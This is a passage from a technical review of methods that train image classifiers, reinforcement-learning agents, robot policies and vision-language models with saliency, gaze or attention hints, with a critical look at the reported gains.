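| ResNet | 10.8 | 2.5 | 67.1 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 77.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 3.7 | 3.8 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 80.6 |
| EfficientNet | 8.8 | 4.4 | 71.3 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| ViT | 7.9 | 3.2 | 80.2 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| Swin | 8.9 | 5.1 | 73.2 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| MaxViT | 7.5 | 4.8 | 74.0 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 94.1 |

The overlap score uses the same kind of map that the loss trained, so a high score shows that the training carried over to new images, but not that the network uses different parts of the image to classify them. The score also penalises small maps. If a network recognises a cat by its head, and the head is a tenth of the cat, the overlap cannot exceed 10% even when the whole map lies on the animal. The low scores of networks trained without hints are therefore weak evidence that they relied on the background.

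CAMAL was more accurate than training without hints in 16 of the 18 combinations, by an average of 3.1 points. Hundal and colleagues found most of the gains statistically significant. The largest gain, 12.0 points for ViT on ultrasound scans, is partly due to an unstable baseline, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.7 points between runs.

CLIP hints also raised accuracy, by about 1.9 points on average, even though they lowered the overlap in 12 of the 18 combinations. CAMAL beat them in only half of the combinations, and its advantage came almost entirely from ResNet and ConvNeXt, where the gap averaged 3.6 points. For the other four networks, exact masks were no better than CLIP's maps. Much of the benefit may therefore not depend on which part of the image the hint highlights. Repeating the training with random masks would test this.

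### Removing and restoring pixels

Hundal and colleagues measured faithfulness by blacking out pixels in order of their Grad-CAM scores and recording how quickly the network's confidence fell. They also started from a black image and restored the pixels in the same order. They summarised each test by the area under the confidence curve, which should be small for removal and large for restoration.

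Compared with CLIP hints, CAMAL reduced the removal area by 39% and increased the restoration area by 35.3%, which is the basis for the claim that it improves faithfulness by over 35%. Compared with training without hints, the changes were only 13.6% and 6.4%. Most of the claimed improvement therefore reflects how badly the CLIP-trained maps performed.

The test also can't distinguish a better map from a changed network. A map that covers the whole cat ranks all the cat's pixels first, and removing them will lower almost any network's confidence. Removing pixels in the mask's order for both networks would show whether their decisions differ. Researchers disagree about whether training on saliency maps makes the maps more faithful in general.

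### Four Doom games

CAMAL can also train an agent that learns from rewards. Hundal and colleagues used four games from ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooter Doom. In three, the agent shoots monsters, and in the fourth it dodges projectiles. The game engine supplies the masks.

Since there is no correct action to use as a label, CAMAL computes the Grad-CAM map for the network's estimate of future reward. With five agents per game and method, CAMAL significantly increased the overlap between the maps and the relevant objects. The average return also rose, but not significantly. The estimate helps to train the agent but doesn't choose its actions, so the map may not match what the actions depend on.

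### ALIGN: learning the masks

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, train a second network, the masker, to produce the hints. Their method, ALIGN, first trains the classifier without hints for 200 steps. It then alternates between the two networks for another 100. The main part of the masker's loss is

(1 − (p_in − p_out))²

where p_in is the classifier's probability for the correct class when it sees only the masked region, and p_out is the probability when it sees only the rest. If these are 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is 0.25. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier's hint loss then compares its Grad-CAM map with the mask.

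These masks contain no human knowledge about what should matter. If the classifier learns in the first 200 steps to recognise boats by the water around them, the masker can lower its loss by marking the water, and the hint loss will then reinforce the shortcut.

Hong and colleagues compared their masks with two alternatives on VLCS, a set of four photograph collections that share five classes. One was the output of SAM, a general segmentation model that is given no information about the task. The other used each pixel's brightness as the hint. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the training and test images come from the same collection.

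| Hint | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 80.3 | 99.95 | 81.8 |
| SAM masks | 85.5 | 77.7 | 99.80 | 79.7 |
| Pixel brightness | 86.9 | 78.8 | 99.86 | 80.1 |
| ALIGN | 86.9 | 80.2 | 99.98 | 82.5 |

On all four collections, SAM's masks lowered accuracy, by up to 2.7 points, and did worse than pixel brightness. ALIGN did not lower accuracy, but it gained at most 1.3 points over no hints and did no better than brightness on VOC2007.

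For the shifted tests, Hong and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on each of the others. Among five methods, ALIGN had the best accuracy in 8 of the 12 pairs. Its average was 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training, but the results varied widely. When the network was trained on LabelMe and tested on Caltech101, accuracy rose from 90.0% to 96.6%, but when it was trained on SUN09 instead, accuracy on Caltech101 fell from 73.4% to 65.8%.

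On Terra Incognita, which contains animal photographs from cameras at four locations, ALIGN had the best accuracy in only 1 of 12 pairs. Its average accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 31.1% for ordinary training and 34.5% for the best of the other methods. Its AUC was the highest in 6 of the 12 pairs.

Despite SAM's poor results, a segmentation model given a suitable phrase can now supply masks almost as good as hand-drawn ones, though someone still has to decide which object to name. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gave GroundedSAM, a version of SAM that accepts text, the name of each image's class and the words "foreground objects". Its masks had an average overlap of 0.93 with the reference masks for 12,419 ImageNet photographs. In *Mind What Matters for Reasoning* (2026), an AI evaluator judged only five of 200 automatic masks made for specific phrases to be unusable or impossible to assess.

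## Control: the agent's own saliency and human gaze

A control policy is a network that chooses actions from camera images, often several times a second. Some policies, like CAMAL's Doom agents, learn by trial and error from rewards. Others imitate demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering a robot through a task. Researchers have tried hints on both kinds.

### Why policies learn shortcuts

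Demonstrations take people time to record, so a robot often learns a new task from a few hundred of them, in scenes that hardly vary. The recordings show how the arm moved, but not which part of the image determined the movement. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* that a policy can therefore fit the demonstrations by relying on the background, the lighting or a nearby object.

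Pooling data from many laboratories doesn't necessarily solve this. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined a collection of over a million robot recordings and found that each dataset varies far less than ordinary image datasets do, and that the datasets barely overlap. The researchers also trained π0, a vision-language-action model (a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements), on two sets of demonstrations, one pairing camera position A with instruction C and the other pairing position B with instruction D. When they gave the robot instruction D with the camera at position A, it carried out instruction C.

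Suppose a dataset has two equal halves that share no camera positions and no tasks. Xing and colleagues measure how strongly position and task are linked by their normalised mutual information, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It equals

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of position and task within each half. With one position and one task per half, C = 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common positions and four tasks per half, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C = 8 and the value falls to 1/3.

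A mask can't remove this shortcut because the camera position affects the whole image, as the view does in chest X-rays. Hints are better suited to shortcuts that come from backgrounds and stray objects.

### Saliency-guided Q-networks

In *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) trained agents without human hints. Their method, SGQN, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method that trains a critic and an actor. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a when the camera shows s. The actor learns to choose actions with a high Q.

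SGQN computes a saliency map of Q by guided backpropagation, and turns it into a mask M that is 1 for the highest 5% of values (2% in two of the tasks) and 0 elsewhere. The first hint loss is

L₁ = average of (Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²

where s ⊙ M is the image with everything outside the mask set to zero. Adding this to the critic's usual loss trains the critic to give the same estimate from the most salient pixels as from the whole image. It resembles sufficiency training, but the network itself supplies both the mask and the target.

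For the second loss, a decoder D has to predict the mask from the network's internal features f:

L₂ = average of BCE(D(f(τ(s)), a), M)

Here τ(s) is the image blended with a random photograph, while M comes from the clean image. The features therefore have to preserve the locations of the important pixels, whichever photograph is blended in.

Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, always with the same background. They then tested the agents on the DeepMind Control Generalization Benchmark. Its "video easy" setting replaces the background with a video, and "video hard" also replaces the ground and the shadows. The table gives average scores out of 1,000.

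| Agent | Training scene | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with L₁ | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with L₂ | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both losses) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

SVEA, the best earlier method on video hard, which also trains on images blended with photographs, scored 836 and 468 on the two shifted tests. Each loss also raised scores in the training scene, so part of its gain comes from better learning. Most of the resistance to new backgrounds comes from using both losses together, since SAC kept 23% of its training score on video hard, the versions with one loss kept 46% and 40%, and SGQN, which uses both, kept 80%.

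SGQN also did best on average in two simulated robot-arm tasks with new colours and textures. But in one of the three peg-insertion test scenes, it scored −72, the worst of the four methods, while the best scored 17.

### The circularity of using one's own map

A network's own saliency map can serve as a hint, which is odd because, like ALIGN's learned masks, it could reinforce a shortcut that the network already uses. The two-input model from the first section, which predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows the problem. Both inputs equal the correct answer throughout training. Suppose the mask keeps only the input with the larger weight. For x₁ = x₂ = 1 and weights (0.6, 0.4), L₁ is 0.4² = 0.16, and training shifts the weights towards (1, 0). Starting from (0.4, 0.6), training shifts them towards (0, 1), which is the shortcut. The loss makes the model rely on fewer inputs, but doesn't indicate which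 ones are right.

Bertoin and colleagues reply that the first maps are close to random, so the mask keeps pixels scattered over the whole image. Neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so the scattered ones are enough to learn from. The critic's usual loss keeps the estimates accurate, and L₁ only selects among functions that already fit. This explains why bad early maps needn't prevent learning, but not why the agent should settle on the figure's body instead of its shadow, which moves with it.

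Part of the missing information probably comes from the blended photographs, which make the background unreliable. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence for this. This related method adds a small network that learns, using only the critic's usual loss, to dim irrelevant pixels before they reach the agent. MaDi averaged 664 on video hard with blended photographs but only 183 without them, barely above SAC's 175. But adding only L₁ to SAC raised its score without any photographs, so the photographs can't be the whole explanation.

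Bertoin and colleagues also used some human knowledge to set the size of the mask. They chose it after looking at a few example masks, and used a smaller one where the moving object was small. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, keeping 5% of the values instead of 2% lowered the score on video hard from 569 to 457.

Quintin Pope found SGQN's gains so large that he suspected a confounder. When Grooten and colleagues reran SGQN on six video easy tasks, it averaged 778, below SVEA (845) and MaDi (863). Different settings may explain part of this. In a task where the agent spins an object with a finger, SGQN scored 956 in the original runs and 592 in the new ones, but Bertoin and colleagues also got only 609 when they held each action for four time steps instead of two. That difference can't explain the results on the task of making a walking figure stand upright, where the score fell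 from 955 to 672 and varied widely between runs. A random-hint control, with random masks of the same size, would show how much of SGQN's gain depends on the map.

### GazeAct: recording where the operator looks

People tend to look at an object just before they handle it, so their gaze can mark the relevant place at each moment of a demonstration. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded gaze during 12,000 demonstrations. Twenty people each performed 40 tasks 15 times, steering a two-armed robot while watching one of its three camera views on a screen. An eye tracker recorded their gaze 300 times a second. Because they were looking at the robot's camera image, each gaze point was already a position in an image the policy would receive.

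The policy receives all three views, but the operator saw only one at a time. A program uses depth and the known camera positions to find the operator's gaze point in the other views, then corrects the location by matching details between the images. In 300 frames that a person checked, the average error was 1.36 patches (the small squares into which the model divides an image). The transfer worked for 71% of the targets in the right wrist camera's view and 79% in the left's. When it fails, the program uses the centre of the image.

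Pani and colleagues blur each gaze point into a spot and add up the spot's weight within each patch. This gives a hint G that sums to one. They compare it with S, the attention that the instruction gives to each patch in the last layer that combines language and vision:

total loss = action loss + λ × KL(G ‖ S)

At run time, the policy needs no gaze and receives the same images, instruction and joint positions as an ordinary one.

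They trained π0.5, the successor to π0, with and without this loss, and tested both versions on a real robot, with 100 trials per version on each of 18 tasks. Half the trials used the usual scene, and the other half used an altered one with, for example, moved objects or unfamiliar distractors. The table shows the tasks with the three largest and two smallest gains, and the total.

| Task | Usual scene, no gaze | Usual scene, gaze | Altered scene, no gaze | Altered scene, gaze |
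|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place cup on plate | 25/50 | 37/50 | 14/50 | 27/50 |
| Open rice cooker | 34/50 | 41/50 | 21/50 | 30/50 |
| Place syringe on tray | 28/50 | 36/50 | 18/50 | 25/50 |
| Place test tube on stand | 26/50 | 30/50 | 16/50 | 16/50 |
| Hit nail with hammer | 37/50 | 37/50 | 25/50 | 28/50 |
| All 18 tasks | 502/900 | 601/900 | 363/900 | 453/900 |

Overall success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, and no task got worse. With 1,800 trials per version, luck in the individual trials can't explain the difference. The gain was about the same in usual scenes (11 points) as in altered ones (10 points). If gaze had mainly removed shortcuts, the altered scenes should have benefited more. Gaze may instead have helped the policy find small targets, such as a button or a handle, which matters in any scene.

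### Which gaze, and how much of it

Pani and colleagues varied the source of the hint and the value of λ on six of these tasks, again with real robots. The table gives the average success rate in per cent.

| Hint | λ | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.5 |
| Equal weight on all patches | not stated | 49.5 |
| Centre of the image | not stated | 55.5 |
| Gaze predicted by an existing model | not stated | 67.2 |
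| Recorded gaze | 0.001 | 73.5 |
| Recorded gaze | 0.01 | 58.0 |
| Recorded gaze | 10 | 38.0 |

The content of the hint matters, since both uninformative hints made the policy worse. Predicted gaze gave more than half the benefit, so a robot might learn from old demonstrations that have no gaze recordings. Aiming the hint at the centre of the image lowered success, which is a reason to leave out frames where the transfer between cameras fails rather than give them a central target.

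The experiments did not include a random-gaze control, which could use gaze from a different moment or demonstration. Unlike the two uninformative hints, this gaze would still form a small moving spot, so it would test whether the spot has to be in the right place.

The benefit is sensitive to λ, and a tenfold increase removed it entirely. The results at λ = 0.001 are the same ones reported in the main experiment, so if Pani and colleagues picked λ from these trials, that would favour gaze on the six tasks. Those tasks gained 14.0 points on average, but the other 12 still gained 8.8.

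The loss also worked with another vision-language-action model, OpenVLA, whose success on six tasks rose from 45.2% to 55.7%. On LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated test in which a robot arm picks up an object from ten different places, success rose from 57.9% to 69.6%, with gains in all ten. The people whose gaze was recorded for this test had only watched the demonstrations on a screen, so gaze seems useful even when the person looking isn't in control. Pani and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of hint sources in this simulation.

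### Masks instead of gaze

Sun and colleagues used a similar attention loss with masks instead of gaze. A small network marks the robot and the relevant objects in each demonstration. To train this network, people placed points on the relevant regions in a few frames, and existing segmentation programs turned the points into masks and tracked them through the rest of the recording. The attention loss is the squared difference between the mask and the policy's attention, averaged over the policy's trainable layers and heads.

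They noticed that the hint loss often pulled the weights in a direction that made the actions worse. When that happens, their method removes the conflicting part of the hint's gradient. With g for the gradient of the action loss and h for that of the hint loss, it replaces h by

h − ((h · g) / (g · g)) g

whenever h · g is negative. For example, if g = (1, 0) and h = (−1, 1), the result is (0, 1), which no longer opposes g. This happened in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, and without the correction training became unstable. Such conflicts might also explain why a larger λ did so much harm in GazeAct.

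On eight simulated tasks, the masks raised π0.5's average success from 83% to 88% in ordinary scenes and from 41% to 71% in scenes with added unrelated objects. On a real robot, with five tasks and 30 trials per task and setting, the averages rose from 60% to 69% and from 27% to 53%, respectively. Unlike in GazeAct, the benefit was much larger in altered scenes than in ordinary ones. Most of Sun and colleagues' altered scenes differ from the training scenes only by extra objects, which the masks leave out. GazeAct's altered scenes could also have the target in a new position, which a policy may fail to reach even if it attends to the right object.

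### Gaze Prompts: drawing the gaze on the image

In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) added human gaze to the model's input. They recorded operators' gaze with a virtual-reality headset, drew a crosshair at each gaze point on the image from the robot's head camera, and trained π0 on the marked images with the usual action loss. There is no operator at run time, so a separate small network predicts the gaze from the last three images and the instruction, and the program draws the crosshair there.

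They compared this with an attention loss that used the same recorded gaze. The table shows the percentage of successful trials out of 50 on a real robot for each task and method.

| Task | No gaze | Attention loss | Crosshair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls of one colour | 38 | 60 | 72 |
| Stack cubes in order | 30 | 44 | 52 |
| Clear a table | 16 | 8 | 44 |
| Fold a towel | 42 | 20 | 44 |
| Put a paper roll on a spindle | 18 | 44 | 72 |
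| Catch a rolling ball | 14 | 24 | 52 |
| Average | 26.3 | 33.3 | 56.0 |

The crosshair did better than the attention loss on every task, but the comparison may understate how well the attention loss can work. Zhou and colleagues took its λ from an earlier study that used synthetic gaze, and in GazeAct a wrong λ was enough to turn an improvement into a drop in performance. They also trained each policy only once.

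Removing the crosshair at run time from the images given to the trained bowl-stacking policy lowered its success rate from 72% to 58%, still well above the 38% without gaze. Much of the benefit on this task therefore came from training with the crosshair, which in that respect works like a hint. With 50 trials each, the drop from 72% to 58% could be due to chance.

In the ball-catching task, control policies trained and tested with a crosshair in a random place succeeded in 10% of trials, compared with 14% for policies with no crosshair. The success rate was 12% when the crosshair marked the ball's current position, 38% when it marked the ball's predicted position half a second later, and 52% when it marked predicted gaze. About 0.95 seconds before their arm began to move, people's eyes settled near the place where they would catch the ball. A mask of the ball would not show that place, so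 gaze can be a better hint than an outline of the relevant object when the task depends on what happens next.

The drawback is that the policy depends on the gaze predictor, and a wrong prediction puts the crosshair in a misleading place. With an attention loss, errors in the gaze data can do harm only during training.

### Removing the rest of the image

A more drastic approach is to delete whatever seems irrelevant before the image reaches the policy. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) does this without training. For the instruction "put spoon on towel", the program finds the spoon, the towel and the robot, and protects them. It then paints a plausible background over objects on a list of likely distractors, such as forks and spatulas.

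In scenes with 18 distractors that resembled the spoon, editing the images raised π0's success rate from 43.0% to 77.5% across 200 simulated trials. Filling the gaps with an average colour gave only 56.5%, so the edited image has to look natural. On a task of putting a carrot on a plate, however, the edited images consistently gave worse results than the originals. Song and colleagues suggest that the other objects provided useful context and that the painting sometimes distorted the scene.

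Deletion is riskier when the program keeps only the objects named in advance. Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, trained simulated robots to put a can in its place, with and without an obstacle in the way. A policy that received only the 3D points belonging to the robot and the selected objects succeeded in 84% of trials without the obstacle but in 7% with it, because the obstacle's points had been deleted. Qi and Yang's own policy, which received the whole image and a learned marker on the selected objects, succeeded in 86% of trials without the obstacle and 83% with it.

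## Vision-language models: training a few attention heads where to look

The attention losses for robots acted on at least one whole layer. In *Look at Where You Think*, Wang, Wu and Wang (2026) trained only 10 of a model's 128 attention heads. They first tested whether the model's answers depend on the most important of those heads. Their method, Localization-Head Alignment (LHA), is for vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The main experiments use Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers.

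The test has 1,396 multiple-choice questions about small details in high-resolution images, drawn from three sets: V\*, HR-Bench 4K and TreeBench. The image encoder turns a 4K photograph into about 8,100 visual tokens, which are vectors that the language model processes alongside the words. A small object, such as a kite in the sky, may cover only a few of these tokens.

### Where small details get lost

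The model could miss the kite because the encoder blurs it, or because the language model fails to use the right tokens. To find out which, Wang and colleagues let the encoder process the whole image, then deleted some of the visual tokens before the language model received them. On 524 questions with marked evidence, accuracy was 60.1% with all the tokens, 60.7% with only those inside the evidence box, and 38.0% with the same number of tokens from elsewhere. The encoder therefore keeps the details. Adding a second copy of the evidence tokens to the full image barely helped (60.9%).

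Wang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in selecting the evidence. Their own result suggests this is only partly true, because accuracy rose by just 0.6 points when the model received only the evidence and had nothing left to select. Accuracy rose by 4.5 points on TreeBench, whose questions relate several objects, but fell by 6.3 on V\*, apparently because an object's surroundings also help.

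They then looked for the heads that do the selecting. Only eight of the model's layers use ordinary attention, with 16 heads each. Using 96 questions for which the location of the evidence was known, they ranked the heads by comparing each head's attention to the evidence box with its attention to equally large boxes elsewhere. The ranking doesn't use the model's answers. Repeating the process on V\* gave a similar ranking, with six of the top eight heads in common.

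A high rank shows only where a head attends, so they also tested the model with heads switched off. Accuracy was 74.1% with all heads on, 73.5% with four random heads from the same layers off, and 60.3% with the top four off. The 13.2-point gap between switching off random heads and the top four is evidence that the top four matter. Attention weights alone can't provide that evidence, as the dispute over attention as explanation showed.

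Some or all of the drop in correct answers may have occurred because the model didn't finish its responses. Without the top four heads, 327 responses reached the length limit before finishing, compared with 24 without the random heads. The 303 additional unfinished responses outnumber the 184 lost correct answers, so they could account for the whole drop. But the model may have written longer responses because it couldn't find the evidence. It also wrote much longer responses when the researchers masked the evidence in the image.

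Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with a test in which the model answered immediately, without reasoning. They chose eight heads using half of the V\* questions and tested the model on the other 95. Switching off those heads lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 36.8%, while switching off eight random heads did not change it.

The heads also focus less on the evidence as the reasoning proceeds. On training questions, the share of the top four heads' visual attention that fell on the evidence dropped from 53% in the first quarter of the reasoning to 40% in the last. There was a similar decline on V\* and TreeBench, but it was the same for right and wrong answers, so the decline alone doesn't explain the errors.

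Total attention to the image also falls, because the growing text takes up more of the heads' attention. When the researchers raised these heads' attention to the image to compensate, accuracy stayed between 73.9% and 74.2%. They therefore designed a loss that changes where in the image the heads attend, regardless of how much attention the image gets.

### The loss, step by step

Let a(v) be the attention that one head gives to visual token v at one position in the text. The share of its visual attention that falls in a region R is

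p(R) = Σ a(v) over R / Σ a(v) over the whole image

Let G contain the tokens inside the evidence box, and let B be an equally large set of background tokens. The head's preference for the evidence, as log-odds, is

s = log (p(G) / p(B))

and the hint loss is the logistic penalty

−log σ(s), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) = p(G) / (p(G) + p(B))

averaged over the chosen heads and positions.

As before, each attention weight is exp(z)/Z, where z is the token's score and the softmax normaliser Z is a sum over all words and visual tokens. The same Z appears in p(G) and p(B), as does the total for the image, so both cancel:

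s = log Σ exp(z) over G − log Σ exp(z) over B

The loss thus depends only on the scores of the evidence and background tokens. A longer text increases Z but leaves the loss unchanged.

Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to text and 10% to the image, including 0.6% to the kite and 0.2% to the background set. Then p(G) = 0.06, p(B) = 0.02 and s = log 3 ≈ 1.10. The preference σ(s) is 0.75 and the loss is about 0.29. If a longer text halves the attention to every part of the image, the kite gets 0.3% and the background set 0.1%, but p(G), p(B) and the loss stay the same.

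A head that attends equally to every token gives G and B equal shares of its attention because they are the same size. Then s = 0, the preference is one half and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the sizes could differ, a large box would score well even if the head didn't favor its tokens.

The derivative of the loss with respect to s is σ(s) − 1, or −0.25 in the example. A training step raises the scores in G and lowers those in B, and these changes get smaller as the preference approaches 1.

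The remaining 92% of the head's visual attention doesn't enter the loss and could lie on a single distracting object. In supervised training, B consists of the unmarked tokens nearest to the evidence, so it never includes a distant distractor. In reinforcement learning, B is a random set, so it will sometimes include any given distractor.

### Why ten heads, and which words

LHA trains only the ten highest-ranked heads, all in layers 15, 19 and 23. Other heads may serve different functions, and Stacey and colleagues also got their best results by training only a few. Testing heads first also reduces the risk of training ones that hardly affect the answer, but Wang and colleagues tested only the top four of the ten by switching them off.

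They apply the loss only where the model's reasoning contains a visual fact. For example, if the model writes "the kite is blue", they train the heads at the position just before "kite". At such positions, the ten heads' average preference for the right object was already about 0.75. At the final answer it was 0.50, no better than equal attention, presumably because the answer follows from facts the model has already written. Only 13.7% of randomly sampled positions concern a visual fact, so applying the loss everywhere would mostly train the heads at positions where the model isn't writing one.

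The first of two training phases is supervised and uses 65 of the model's own correct responses, mostly to counting questions. Only 15 of these responses contain a suitable fact, and the hint loss acts on 44 tokens in total. At every update, the researchers rescale the hint loss so that its gradient for the attention weights is at most a tenth as long as that of the ordinary loss. This avoids searching for a fixed λ, a setting GazeAct was very sensitive to.

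The second phase is reinforcement learning with GRPO, which OISD also builds on. The hint loss now applies only to responses with the correct answer.

### What the hint loss added

The table shows accuracy (%) and average response length. The last two rows use a different reinforcement learning setup from the two above them.

| Training | Accuracy | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5-4B | 74.1 | 4,678 |
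| Supervised, no hint loss | 74.7 | 3,730 |
| Supervised, hint loss | 76.1 | 3,940 |
| Supervised without hint loss, then reinforcement learning | 74.4 | 3,876 |
| Supervised with hint loss, then the same reinforcement learning | 76.1 | 3,112 |
| Supervised with hint loss, then reinforcement learning without it | 75.7 | 3,709 |
| Hint loss in both phases (LHA) | 76.6 | 3,541 |

LHA scored 2.5 points higher than the original model and slightly higher than ViCrop (75.9%), which uses extra passes to find and enlarge part of each image.

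In supervised training, the hint loss added 1.4 points, or 19 questions. This is weak evidence by itself because the model samples its words at random, so retesting the same model changes the number of correct answers by about 15. After identical reinforcement learning, the difference was 1.8 points before rounding, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 2.9. It was 2.1 points when the model always chose the most likely next word.

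Keeping the loss during reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 0.9 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.2, so it may have had no effect. Wang and colleagues trained each reinforcement learning version only once, so the intervals do not include variation between training runs.

Supervised training with the hint loss gave slightly longer responses than training without it. After the same reinforcement learning, responses from the model trained with the hint loss were 20% shorter than those from the model trained without it, and LHA's responses were 24% shorter than the original model's.

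The 1.8-point advantage came largely from questions that combine several objects, such as the spatial questions in V\* (4.0 points) and the cross-object questions in HR-Bench (3.5 points). Accuracy was nearly unchanged on HR-Bench's single-object questions and fell by 2.4 points on TreeBench's perception questions. This is not quite the pattern one would expect from the diagnosis.

The larger change in attention also did not come with the clearer gain in accuracy. During reinforcement learning, the hint loss raised the heads' preference for the evidence from 0.76 to 0.86 on a fixed set of responses, while training without it left the preference at 0.76. The accompanying gain in accuracy was 0.9 points, which is uncertain. Supervised training improved accuracy more clearly, but the preference afterwards was 0.76, close to the roughly 0.75 that the researchers had measured in the original model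 on other responses.

The same was true of an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which answers without reasoning. Supervised training with a similar loss raised the share of visual attention on the evidence from 0.19 to 0.56, while ordinary training raised it to 0.21. Accuracy on V\* and TreeBench was 52.5% with the loss and 51.7% without it. The accuracy gap grew to 2.5 points after reinforcement learning.

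The comparisons by Wang and colleagues show that adding the loss helped, but not that it had to use the right regions or heads. They did not train the model with wrong boxes or apply the loss to randomly chosen heads, and they used random heads only in the tests that switched heads off. On older models, HINT and SCR had gained as much from random hints as from human ones.

### EASE: an averaged map, tested with wrong boxes

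Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attend to Evidence*, did train with wrong boxes. Their method, EASE, adds an attention loss to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and like LHA applies it only to correct responses. It averages the attention of all heads in one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and compares this map with a target:

target = 0.9 × spots on the evidence + 0.1 × equal weight everywhere

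hint loss = KL(attention ‖ target)

Each spot is a bell curve centred on an evidence box. The equal weight keeps the target above zero, which this direction of the divergence requires. Other AI models drew the boxes for about 128,000 training examples, which cost about $48 in fees.

On three models, EASE's average score across 11 benchmarks was 2.5 to 3.1 points higher than DAPO's. Hu and colleagues then varied the hints and the layer on one of these models, Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives average scores on three of the benchmarks.

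| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| DAPO, no hint loss | 79.6 |
| EASE | 81.8 |
| Boxes slightly displaced in half of the examples | 81.2 |
| Boxes in random places | 76.2 |
| Boxes moved completely off the evidence | 76.3 |
| Correct boxes, early layer | 78.6 |
| Correct boxes, final layer | 78.1 |
| Correct boxes, loss on wrong answers too | 78.4 |

The content of the hint clearly matters here. Correct boxes beat random ones by 5.6 points, but random hints did harm, as they did with VisFIS. The 2.2-point gain over DAPO is therefore the fairer measure. When the loss was applied to an unsuitable layer, even correct boxes made the model worse than DAPO, which supports finding out which parts of a model to train before applying the loss.

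Hu and colleagues also used 1,000 new examples to check whether the model's answers depend on the evidence. Masking the evidence lowered EASE's accuracy from 82.3% to 10.9%, and DAPO's from 79.0% to 19.6%. Masking an equally large area elsewhere lowered accuracy only to 76.1% for EASE and 73.4% for DAPO. The model trained with EASE therefore relied more on the evidence than DAPO's did, so the loss affected its answers as well as its attention map.

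LHA avoids a drawback of averaging attention over heads. Suppose one of 16 heads gives 80% of its visual attention to the evidence and the other 15 give 5% each. The average is 9.7%, and it would rise to only 10.9% if the specialised head reached 100%. The loss can therefore fall substantially only if heads with other functions also attend more to the evidence.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with EASE and got 73.6%, 3.0 points below LHA. That gap may not be due only to the choice of heads, because LHA also had a supervised phase and used different reinforcement learning settings. A closer comparison is how much each attention loss improved on reinforcement learning alone. EASE's loss added nothing, since DAPO alone also scored 73.6%, while LHA's added the uncertain 0.9 points.

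### Faithful-MR1: an inserted focus token

Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-MR1*, create a separate place for the hint. They add an instruction to collect the relevant visual clues in a special "focus" token, which the model processes before it begins to reason. If m is the share of the token's total attention that falls on the evidence boxes, the hint loss is

−0.8 log m − 0.2 log (1 − m)

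which is lowest at m = 0.8. The loss averages this over heads in the last four attention layers. Unlike LHA's, it also controls how much attention goes to the image, because attention to text lowers m.

A later phase rewards the model for using the image at the right moments. The program masks the boxed evidence and finds the response words whose predicted probabilities change most. A correct response earns an extra reward if the model attends to the image more than twice as strongly at those words as at the others. Here the boxes determine when the model should attend to the image, but the reward doesn't specify where.

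On seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO alone averaged 47.9%. Ordinary supervised training before GRPO raised this to 48.6%, adding the focus token and its loss raised it to 49.2%, and adding the reward raised it to 51.3%. Most of the gain attributable to attention therefore came from the reward. The paper reports no training with wrong boxes, and its experiments don't show whether an extra token without the loss would have brought the same 0.6-point gain.

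### AVAR: more attention to the whole image

AVAR uses no boxes. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision*, divided models' attention to the image by their attention to the system prompt, the general instructions that precede the question. Across ten models, this ratio correlated at 0.96 with average accuracy on mathematical questions about images. Differences in the models' training could have raised both the ratio and the accuracy.

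AVAR's supervised phase adds one loss for attending too little to the image and another for attending too much to the system prompt. In reinforcement learning, correct responses earn a reward that grows with the ratio of image attention to system-prompt attention. The reward can therefore rise when the model attends less to the system prompt, even if it doesn't attend more to the image.

On seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 49.1%. Training on new data that often refers back to the image raised the average to 51.0%, and adding the attention losses raised it to 52.6%. Reinforcement learning with an attention reward raised it to 56.1%, but the 3.5-point gain can't be attributed entirely to the attention reward because reinforcement learning was introduced in the same step.

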